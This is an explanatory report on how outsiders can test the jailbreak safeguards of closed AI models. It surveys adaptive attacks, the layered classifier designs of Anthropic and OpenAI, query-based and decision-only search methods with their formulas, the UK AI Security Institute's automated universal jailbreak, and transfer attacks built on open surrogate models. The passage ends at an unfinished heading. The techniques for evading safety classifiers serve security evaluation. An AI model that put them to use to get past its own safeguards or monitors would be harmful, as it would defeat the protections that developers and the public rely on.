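# Can outsiders test the safeguards of closed AI systems with strong adaptive attacks?

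## What is an adaptive attack, and what changes when the target is a closed product?

The most capable large language models, AI systems that respond to text with text, are commercial products. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of these models, called "weights", on their own servers, so the models are known as closed-weight models. Customers use them through an app or through an API, which lets the customers' own software send inputs and receive outputs. Because a model that helps with chemistry homework might also help someone make a weapon, developers add safeguards and publish claims about how well they work. An outsider who wants to check such a claim usually has little more access than a paying customer.

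### The basic terms

A safeguard is any measure a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help. As a harmless stand-in, consider a cooking assistant whose owner has forbidden dessert recipes. The owner adds two safeguards, training the model to decline requests for these recipes and using a filter to check each answer before the user gets it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a user might get a complete cake recipe from the cooking assistant by asking it to play a pastry chef in a story. Published definitions differ slightly on what fails. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes jailbreaks as prompts that coerce a model into harmful output. Kumari's *Explained* gives Microsoft's definition, a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. Microsoft's definition fits commercial products better,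 because a filter may still block an answer that the model would give.

If the same story about the pastry chef also produces tarts, ice cream and nearly everything else on the forbidden list, it is a universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, under which the approach must reliably yield highly detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They reason that a novice attempting a dangerous technical process has many questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional lucky reply is of little use. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a recent universal jailbreak drew help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

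An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the specific defense it targets. For example, a tester might notice that the dessert filter reacts to the word "sugar" and then look for recipes that never mention it. Working through a list of last year's tricks would not count as adaptive.

The attack success rate can be a share of requests or a share of attempts. Suppose the tester wants 20 dessert recipes, makes ten attempts at each, and gets 15 of them, each on a single attempt. The rate is 75% by request and 7.5% by attempt. It also depends on what counts as getting the recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, counts an answer as harmful if it earns at least half the score that an unguarded model earns on a checklist of technical details. The threshold matters because jailbreaks often damage the answers they extract. Claude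 Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions without a jailbreak, and 49% and 32.3% with two different jailbreaks.

### Why a tester has to adapt

Testing a defense against a fixed list of attacks shows only how well it stops those attacks. The designers may have trained it on the same attacks or similar ones, and a real attacker can study the defense before choosing an approach. Image recognition researchers learned this years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, as attacks written for each published defense broke one after another. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims".

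In October 2025 a group of researchers from several laboratories showed how large the gap can be. They took twelve recent defenses, most of which had come with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods tuned to it. Most of the twelve fell more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model that its makers had trained to ignore planted instructions, had let through 2% of the attacks in a standard fixed test; the adaptive search succeeded in 96% of cases. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every request. (Two other researchers, Schwinn and Geisler, had also reached 100% against it, and *Revisiting JBShield* notes that they needed only three changes to the attack in the original evaluation.)

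The adaptive search did not always succeed. A filter called PIGuard limited its success rate to 71% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the system then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the other models, regardless of the defense used. The fixed attack never worked on it, and the adaptive search worked in 75% of cases, with or without a filter called PromptGuard.

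The automated attacks mostly repeated a loop of proposing an input, scoring the response, and using the better attempts to write the next ones. Attackers differ widely in how much they know when they score a response. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. Some black-box attackers get score feedback, a number that shows how close an attempt came, while others get decision-only feedback, which is just a yes or no. The researchers found that yes-or-no feedback reduced their search to something like random guessing, so they had a second language model grade each failure from 1 to 10.

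The attackers also had help that a customer would lack. Against one defense they used gradients, which show how each small change to an input would change the model's output and can't be calculated without the weights. For several others they read the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. When the target was a filter, they saw its confidence score as well as its verdict. The search could send 800 queries per scenario, although it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. A full description of MELON, a defense that runs the model twice and compares the results, raised the search's success rate against it to 95%, from 76% with no description.

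In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, human participants did better than the automated search, even though they did not know which defense they faced, or whether there was one. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This is encouraging for outside testers, but few commercial products give as much feedback as the participants had. The competitors could watch the model's reasoning and tool use as it worked, and they got an automatic verdict on every submission.

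The percentages may not hold for jailbreaks of commercial chatbots. Ten of the twelve defenses dealt with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for someone else, and only two dealt with jailbreaks. Most were research prototypes or small filters that anyone can download. Google's Model Armor was the one proprietary filter, and the search beat it 90% of the time when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56% of the time when it protected GPT-5 Mini. The results are strong evidence that a low score on a fixed test means little, but weaker evidence about what a large company can build when it controls the whole system.

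### The layers of a production safeguard

A production safeguard, one used for paying customers, normally has several layers. The model's training leads it to refuse many requests. Separate programs called classifiers check the text going into and coming out of the model. Staff and software also review accounts that repeatedly cause trouble.

Anthropic has published the most detail on the middle layer. In the system that Sharma and colleagues describe, the developers write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model uses the rules to generate many synthetic questions and answers, which the team translates, rephrases and rewrites in the form of known jailbreaks. The team then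 trains one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or a piece of one) and cuts the answer off once the score crosses a threshold.

This system lowered the attack success rate on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The prompts included attacks aimed at classifiers, but nobody revised them in response to what this system blocked, so the 4.4% is closer to a result from a fixed list of prompts than to one from an adaptive attack. When Anthropic opened a public demonstration in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within the week.

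Later testing showed that, because the two classifiers worked separately, an attacker could split a request into harmless-looking pieces or have the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question. It was more robust but cost about 50% more to run.

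They offset the extra computation with a lightweight first check. As the model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate how likely the exchange is to be harmful, which adds almost no computation because the model produces the activations anyway. The probe screens all traffic and sends any exchange that scores above a threshold, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier built from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides based on a blend of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). The first check can tolerate many false alarms, since each one uses only a little extra computation and the user notices nothing.

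Cunningham and colleagues report that the system uses one fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, and Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In a month's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic presents this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but it includes everything the system flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of traffic. Anthropic also describes it as an 87% drop from the original system. That claim is less solid than the saving in computation, and somewhat flattering, because the drop is measured from the 2025 paper's 0.38%, whereas the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic when rerun for the newer paper.

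An outside tester can't tell whether a question passed the probe or was examined and cleared by the second classifier, because both look the same to the user. The tester also can't rebuild the probe, because it depends on activations that never leave the developer's servers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems, like Anthropic's, run their checks in stages, with a light filter for sensitive topics such as biology before a classifier that uses more compute.

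Researchers disagree about whether layering of this kind holds up better than the twelve defenses did. The October 2025 researchers concluded that stacking more filters does not solve the problem. Cunningham and colleagues report one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on their final system, and no universal jailbreak. Their classifiers are far larger than the filters in the October study, which may account for much of the difference. But the attackers in the Anthropic program worked through an API without access to the classifiers' scores. The preceding version had also survived its bounty program, but according to a footnote, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

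Public tests exercise account monitoring less than any other layer. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout its week-long 2025 demonstration so that people could search for weaknesses in one fixed system. The company wrote that on a live product it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers in response. Software around the layers can also fail. During the first bounty program, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on this error, which a test of the classifier alone would not have revealed.

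### What a tester has to work with

The table sets out typical conditions. Individual papers and products vary, and a company can grant a chosen tester more.

| | Published research attack | Public API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Often, when the target is an open model | No | No |
| Gradients | Where the weights are available | No | No |
| Scores | Often, including a filter's confidence | Rarely for safeguards; some APIs return word probabilities | No |
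| Which layer blocked | Usually known | Sometimes, from an error or stop message | Seldom clear |
| Fixed version | Yes, on the researcher's own copy | Often for the model, not necessarily for the filters around it | No |
| Permission | Not needed from a provider for a local copy | Depends on the terms of service or a bounty program | Depends on the terms of service |

Some of these restrictions also apply to criminals. A criminal doesn't have a closed model's weights either, so testing without them is realistic in that respect. But only honest testers have reason to worry about permission. Testers can also get better feedback than real attackers. Anthropic pointed out that its demonstration graded answers automatically, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

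### Two claims that sound alike

One jailbreak that others can reproduce and grade is enough to show that a safeguard can be broken, regardless of how someone found it. Developers mostly concede in general terms that their safeguards can be broken. Anthropic, for example, writes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses.

It is much harder to show that a safeguard cannot be broken within a given query budget than to show that it can, because the claim covers every attack that fits the budget, including those nobody has thought of. (A query budget is the number of inputs an attacker can send before money, time, usage limits or a ban stop them.) A failed attack supports the claim only to the extent that the attack was strong. This claim is also the one that matters for policy, since a jailbreak that takes an expert team several months poses a different danger from one that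 a teenager can copy from a forum.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has issued a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The scale scores how hard a jailbreak is to find separately from how much it lets an attacker do, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A technique that anyone can look up gets three points for ease of discovery, while one that requires heavy spending, elevated access or specialised infrastructure gets zero.

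The same distinction applies to comparisons by outsiders. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions against four frontier models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest models and none on the two strongest. These results settle the first claim for the weaker pair, but for the stronger pair they show only that these attacks, with the effort FAR.AI put into them, were not enough.

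## How much can an attacker learn from the system's answers alone?

An attacker who cannot see inside a system can still use query-based search, by making a small change to an input and keeping it only if the answer is better than the last one. The automated attacks of October 2025 used this method, and a person who keeps rewording a refused request is doing the same thing.

The number of queries the loop takes depends mostly on how finely the attacker can tell a better answer from a worse one. Suppose the cooking assistant's dessert filter blocks every request with a suspicion score above 0.50 and shows the user the score. A tester swaps one word in a request for a cake recipe, and the score falls from 0.97 to 0.94. The filter still blocks the request, but the tester knows that the new word helped and can build on it. With decision-only feedback, the tester would see "blocked" both times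 and could not rank the two versions.

### What a gradient costs without the weights

Researchers first worked out how much effort an attack takes with each kind of feedback by studying image classifiers, programs that give a picture a label such as "dog". The mathematics is easier for images than for text because an attacker can change a pixel by 1% but can't change a word by 1%. The attacker tries to make an adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough that the classifier chooses the wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one.

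An attacker with the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. An attacker without them has to measure it. The simplest method, finite differences, raises one color value of one pixel by a small amount h, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two scores:

slope for value i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here x is the image, f is the classifier's score for the label the attacker wants, and eᵢ means a change to value i alone. Every value takes two queries. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a single gradient takes 301,056 queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did the same calculation for images of 299 by 299 pixels and got 536,406 queries. They noted that a targeted attack sometimes needs hundreds of gradient steps, which would bring the total above 50 million. Their attack avoided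 the full calculation by adjusting a few values at a time and prioritizing the pixels that mattered most.

A cheaper method changes all the pixels at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, added a pattern of random noise to the image, subtracted the same pattern from it, and compared the two scores. If the score rises with the pattern and falls without it, the pattern points partly in the right direction. They repeated this with n patterns u₁ to uₙ and averaged the patterns, each weighted by the difference it made:

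estimated gradient = (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

The number σ sets the strength of the noise. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. With n random patterns and d values in the image, it captures only about √(n/d) of the true gradient's direction. For 25 patterns and a 299 by 299 image, that is about 1%, so a step gains roughly 1% of what an equally long step along the true gradient would gain. But the estimate takes 50 queries instead of 536,406, less than 0.01% as many, so the attacker gains about a hundred times as much per query.

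Ilyas and colleagues then ran targeted attacks on one classifier under three levels of feedback, allowing the same amount of change to the image each time.

| What the attacker sees | Images tested | Attack success rate, by image | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score for every label | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

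When the system returned full scores, a typical attack took about 2% as many queries from start to finish as finite differences would need to estimate one gradient. Without any scores, it took more than 200 times as many queries as with them. Most of that increase came from replacing the missing score, which the attack did by sending 50 slightly altered copies of each image and checking how often the target label still appeared. Each gradient estimate used 50 images, so it took 2,500 queries instead of 50.

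Ilyas and colleagues cite the price of a commercial image filter from the company Clarifai, which is $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. At that rate, the median attack described above would cost about $28 with scores and about $6,500 with labels only. Neither cost would stop a determined attacker, but a researcher would find it expensive to test a few hundred images with labels only.

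They also attacked a commercial product, Google's Cloud Vision service. It returned a list of labels whose length varied from image to image, with "confidence scores" that were not probabilities, and Google did not publish the full set of labels. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in a photograph of skiers, checking that "dog" stayed on the list. The final picture looked like the skiers, but the service labeled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The researchers allowed twice as much change per pixel as in the laboratory test, and one picture can't establish a success rate. It does show that the service's scores were enough to guide the search, even though they were incomplete and were not probabilities.

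### Searching with only a yes or no

The figure of 2.7 million queries came from one method, so it doesn't show that decision-only attacks are impractical in general. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) had already described another, the Boundary Attack. It starts with an image that the classifier gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it toward the original picture in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

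On ResNet-50, a standard network, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries before it stopped improving. DeepFool, an attack that uses gradients, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the same network. However, the Boundary Attack spent most of its queries shrinking a change that was already small. In one targeted example, people could see only a cat in the picture after about 10,000 queries, but the classifier still labeled it a Dalmatian.

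The Boundary Attack throws away its failures, although a failed step also says something about where the boundary between right and wrong labels lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of both. Their attack first finds a point very close to the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a wrongly labeled image and the original. It then sends a batch of random variations, initially 100, and averages them:

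estimated direction = (1 / B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

B is the number of variations, δ sets their size, and φ is +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is right again. This estimate is close to the one that uses scores, except that +1 or −1 replaces each score. The attack takes a step in the estimated direction, returns to the boundary and repeats.

On small images, with a tight limit on changes to any pixel, HopSkipJump needed 1,000 queries to reach a success rate of about 70%, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000. On 224 by 224 images, an attacker who never saw a score could use 1,000 queries to fool the classifier on half the pictures without changing any color value by more than 16 steps out of 255. Estimating just one gradient by finite differences would take 301,056 queries, about 300 times as many.

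Targeted attacks still needed many more queries. On the larger images, the targeted version needed 20,000 queries to get about as close to the original picture as the untargeted version did with 1,000, and even with 25,000 it did not match attacks that use the weights. Getting a usable answer out of a chatbot is more like the targeted case, because most changes in the output are useless to the attacker.

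Brendel and colleagues also tested two of Clarifai's commercial models, which recognized more than 500 brands and more than 10,000 celebrities respectively. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. Both models were harder to fool than the laboratory networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise, but most were nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

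Researchers had another reason to care about decision-only attacks. A defense called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but it later turned out that the defense had only made the gradients useless to the attacker. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, broke the defended networks too. On one of the two datasets, it needed only slightly larger changes to the input than on undefended networks. On the other, the squared size of the change roughly doubled, so the defense may have helped a little there. Hiding information can make a weakness hard to find without removing it, and a tester whose attack relies on that information may mistake the difficulty for evidence that the system is secure.

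### Why a strong safeguard gives so little away

The decision-only image attacks all started from an input that already fooled the classifier. Such an input was trivial to find, because random noise or a photograph of something else would do. Someone testing a strong safeguard may have no comparable starting point. A question about baking bread gets past the dessert filter but doesn't produce a cake recipe, and the filter blocks every request for a cake recipe.

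Information theory puts a number on this problem. If a share p of attempts gets through, the average yes-or-no answer carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is what a fair coin toss carries, and no yes-or-no answer can carry more on average. An answer that the attacker could have predicted carries very little. At p = 1/1,000 the rare successes contribute 0.0100 bits to the average and the routine failures 0.0014, for a total of about 0.011.

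| Share of attempts that get through | Most information per answer | Fewest answers needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 88 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 bits | about 47,000 |

If one attempt in 1,000 got through, the 800 queries allowed per scenario in the October 2025 search would give an attacker about nine bits of information in total, enough to pick one option out of roughly 500. A filter that returns a suspicion score from 0 to 1, to two decimal places, could reveal much more. Each score has 101 possible values and could carry up to 6.7 bits per query, and the attacker receives it even when the request is blocked.

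The attacker faces the same difficulty when judging whether a change to the attack helped. If a change doubles the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the attacker would need about 23,500 attempts with each version to detect the improvement by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). Detecting a rise from 40% to 80% would take about 20 attempts with each. Improving an attack therefore takes far more attempts against a strong safeguard than against a weak one, even though the attacker follows the same steps.

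An outside tester can learn even less than these figures suggest, because it is often unclear which layer blocked a request. If the tester misreads one answer in ten, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, even when yes and no are equally likely. The October researchers' workaround was to have a second model grade the failures. This helps when the target writes a refusal that came close to compliance, but not when a filter returns the same error every time, because the grader then has nothing to compare.

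### Token probabilities as a source of scores

Language models offered outsiders a score for a while. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, called "logprobs". Ordinary developers use them as a measure of confidence. An attacker can use them to tell a firm refusal from one where the model nearly complied, even when the written replies are identical.

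Two groups exploited this in 2024. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used token probabilities to guide a random search. They reported that their attacks succeeded on all or nearly all requests to models from several developers, as judged by a language model, although a hand-written prompt contributed to that success. Anthropic's Claude models didn't return probabilities, so the researchers attacked them with methods that don't need any. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase and colleagues ran a guided search against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's separate moderation classifier, which they evaded nearly every time.

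Those systems are now old, and the probabilities have become harder to get. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that OpenAI had not offered them for any "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem before answering, since o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, however, a developer reports getting probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, though the list was empty when the request also specified a fixed output format.

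Google added log probabilities later and then appears to have withdrawn them from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer reports that requests for them had worked with preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro but later returned an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another customer reports getting no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

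Most of this evidence comes from customers' posts about particular settings, and a company can restore or remove the feature at any time. It is also unclear whether security was a reason for the changes. Either way, testers of many current models would lack the probabilities that guided the attacks of 2024. Even where the probabilities are still available, they describe the model's choice of words and don't show how close an input came to passing a separate classifier.

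### The UK AI Security Institute's result

Automated search can defeat a good classifier using only its decisions as feedback, although it was reasonable to think otherwise until early 2026. On February 17, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, announced an automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks against two safeguards in commercial use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. According to the conference abstract, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the attack uses "only a single bit of information per query", namely whether the classifier flagged the interaction.

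AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports the following results on questions about biological misuse that the search had not used. The score measures how many specific technical details from a checklist appear in an answer. Each question got 50 attempts, and the last column counts only the best attempt per question.

| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
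| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | about $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, with basic prompting strategies added | Same search | Same search | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | about $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The attack raised the average score against Constitutional Classifiers from 0% to 25.5%. This is an average over answers, so it does not mean that a quarter of the questions got complete answers. Some ordinary prompting then raised the score to 68%, which suggests that the 25.5% understates how much the classifiers were letting through. That score was low partly because of how the model answered the requests that reached it.

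AISI's attack took less than a third as many queries as the 2018 label-only attack on images, which needed a median of 2.7 million to alter one picture. The image attack also had to start a new search for each picture, while AISI's found something that worked on many questions, so an attacker would need to run the search only once. At one bit each, the 660,000 answers carried at most about 80 kilobytes of information, less than a typical photograph.

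Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated black-box attack it knew of to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and that it would have met its bounty program's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had succeeded against the GPT-5 input classifier without starting from human-written jailbreaks. These confirmations are strong evidence because the two companies had the most reason to dispute the result.

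AISI automated only the attack on the classifiers. To get past the model's own refusals, it added a basic jailbreak found by people, which it says is much easier to develop than an attack on the classifiers. The result is therefore evidence about the classifiers, and a complete attack still needed some human work.

The prices are also misleading on their own because they cover only the search. Developing the method took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets. A criminal group with $330 but no comparable expertise could not have achieved the same result. That protection may weaken over time, because others can reuse a method once it has been invented. AISI tried to preserve the protection by withholding the attack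 strings, the code and some details of the algorithm.

AISI shared its findings with both companies before publication, and both have since developed measures against this attack, so the scores describe the safeguards at the time of the test. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would solve the problem, because attackers can use the method to search for new weaknesses after a developer fixes the old ones. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

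AISI did not face that defense in its own test because its accounts were exempt from bans. It says repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban. An ordinary customer who tried to send 660,000 queries would have had to get past the provider's account monitoring as well as its classifier.

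## Can an attack developed on an open model test a closed one?

A tester who can't send hundreds of thousands of queries to a closed model can develop the attack on an open model, called a surrogate, and try only the finished version on the closed one. Researchers say the attack transfers if it also works on the closed model.

In the cooking example, a tester who can't study the owner's dessert filter could build a similar one. The tester can see every score their own filter produces, compute its gradients and make a million attempts without anyone's permission. If some wording gets cake recipes past it, the tester can try the same wording on the real assistant in only a handful of queries. The method works to the extent that the two filters make the same mistakes, which the tester usually can't know in advance.

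### From image classifiers to chatbots

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues sent inputs to a classifier, recorded the label it returned for each, and trained a surrogate network to give the same labels. They needed 2,000 queries to train surrogates with more than 100,000 parameters. Other researchers had used 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of another network. The surrogates were less accurate copies than that one, but an attack can still work if changes to an input that push the surrogate toward a mistake usually push the target toward one too.

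*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported that attacks using 800 queries per target produced error rates of 96% on a classification service from Amazon and 89% on one from Google. The substitute's design seemed to make little difference. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a neural network could stand in for a decision tree, which works very differently.

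Zou, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used open models to search for suffixes, strings of apparently meaningless text that get a model to comply with a harmful request when added to it. Some of these suffixes also worked on closed models. Later papers use their search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), as a standard comparison.

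### How well attacks transfer to newer closed models

Suffixes of this kind mostly fail on newer products. *TAO-Attack* (2026) developed an improved version on Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot. This version worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's model from the early days of ChatGPT, but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini Flash models.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found the same with prompt injection against AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email. The researchers selected suffixes that had worked on the open model Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The suffixes succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 7.7%.

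Other kinds of attack have transferred much better. The table compares GCG suffixes with the newer attacks each paper proposes. All were developed without access to the closed model's weights. The sources are *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), and *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Wu and colleagues give a range because they tested two versions of their attack.

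| Source | Closed target | GCG suffixes | The source's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* | OpenAI o4-mini | 2.0% | 64.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% | 71.3% |
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | GPT-4.1 | 31.3% | 46.7% |
| | GPT-5 | 0% | 18.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 16–26% |
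| | GPT-4.1 | – | 23–36% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 29–44% |

The papers used different requests and graders, so only figures within a row are directly comparable. All of these closed models date from 2025. The low rates for suffixes may reflect the weakness of suffix attacks as much as poor transfer. On Qwen3-4B, where Hofer and colleagues had full access, GCG succeeded in about 24% of attempts, while a method that used only the model's responses reached 45%. Replacing the gradients with random guesses did not make GCG worse. The main advantage of a surrogate may therefore be unlimited attempts rather than access to its internals.

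Papers disagree about whether suffixes still transfer. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports that a variant developed on Vicuna-7B did about as well on a group of closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the original suffixes had done in 2023. Differences in grading may explain part of the disagreement. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that weak graders often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even when it contains nothing harmful. The choice of surrogate matters too. *SALSA* (2026) reports that an earlier program for generating suffixes did well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its results on GPT-4o depended sharply on which open models had supplied its training examples.

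The clearest negative result comes from *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle payments, which replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models on three of its levels. Only 83 attacks beat any model, 43 of those beat exactly one, and none beat more than five. Switching to another model would probably have stopped a given attack, but as the paper points out, it would have given no general protection.

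### Why an attack works on one model and not another

Angell and colleagues looked for a measurable property that predicts transfer. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, sampled ten answers to each, and compared every pair of models. They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts whose activations, the model's internal numbers, were closest to its own. They did this separately in each model and then compared the two sets of links between prompts:

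similarity = (links found in both models) / (links found in either model)

Suppose two models each list 100 neighbors for every prompt, and 50 of them are on both lists. Together the lists contain 150 different neighbors, so the models' similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed good transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

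The researchers then made some surrogates more similar to their targets by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. They trained each of these surrogates on its target's answers to 52,000 harmless questions and no harmful ones. For one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks developed on the retrained surrogate transferred better to the target. The method resembles the one Papernot and colleagues used in 2016 to build substitute image classifiers, but it took 26 times as many queries.

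All the targets in this experiment were open models, partly because the similarity measure requires activations, which an outsider can't get from a closed model. Distillation of this kind also copies the model without the filters around it, because answers to harmless questions reveal very little about where a separate classifier would block a request. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers as a defense, since training a model to refuse does not remove the similarity that their attack relies on.

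A tester without access to activations can at least choose a surrogate from the same developer. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) studied models that accept both text and images. Attacks transferred better when closed models were paired with plausible open relatives, in some cases from the same company, than when they were paired at random. However, family is only a rough guide to transfer. The attacks that Wu and colleagues developed on Qwen2.5-14B worked better on Yi-6B, from an unrelated company, than on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family.

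An attack can also fit its surrogate too closely. Of the two versions Wu and colleagues tested, the one that generally did better when optimized on the target itself transferred less well to every other model. One explanation, from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), is that the text added by the attack draws the surrogate's attention away from the words that reveal a harmful purpose. Another model weights those words differently, so the distraction may not work on it. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), the best predictor of transfer was how far a suffix shifted a model's internal state away from refusal. This is consistent with transferable attacks exploiting something the models have in common.

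Most of these studies used a surrogate for the model alone. A production safeguard also has classifiers, which the developer may have trained on private data and may have no open counterpart. Wu and colleagues list such filters as one possible reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted their attacks better than the open models did, but their experiment could not separate the effect of filters from the effects of model size and training.

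### STACK and the copied pipeline

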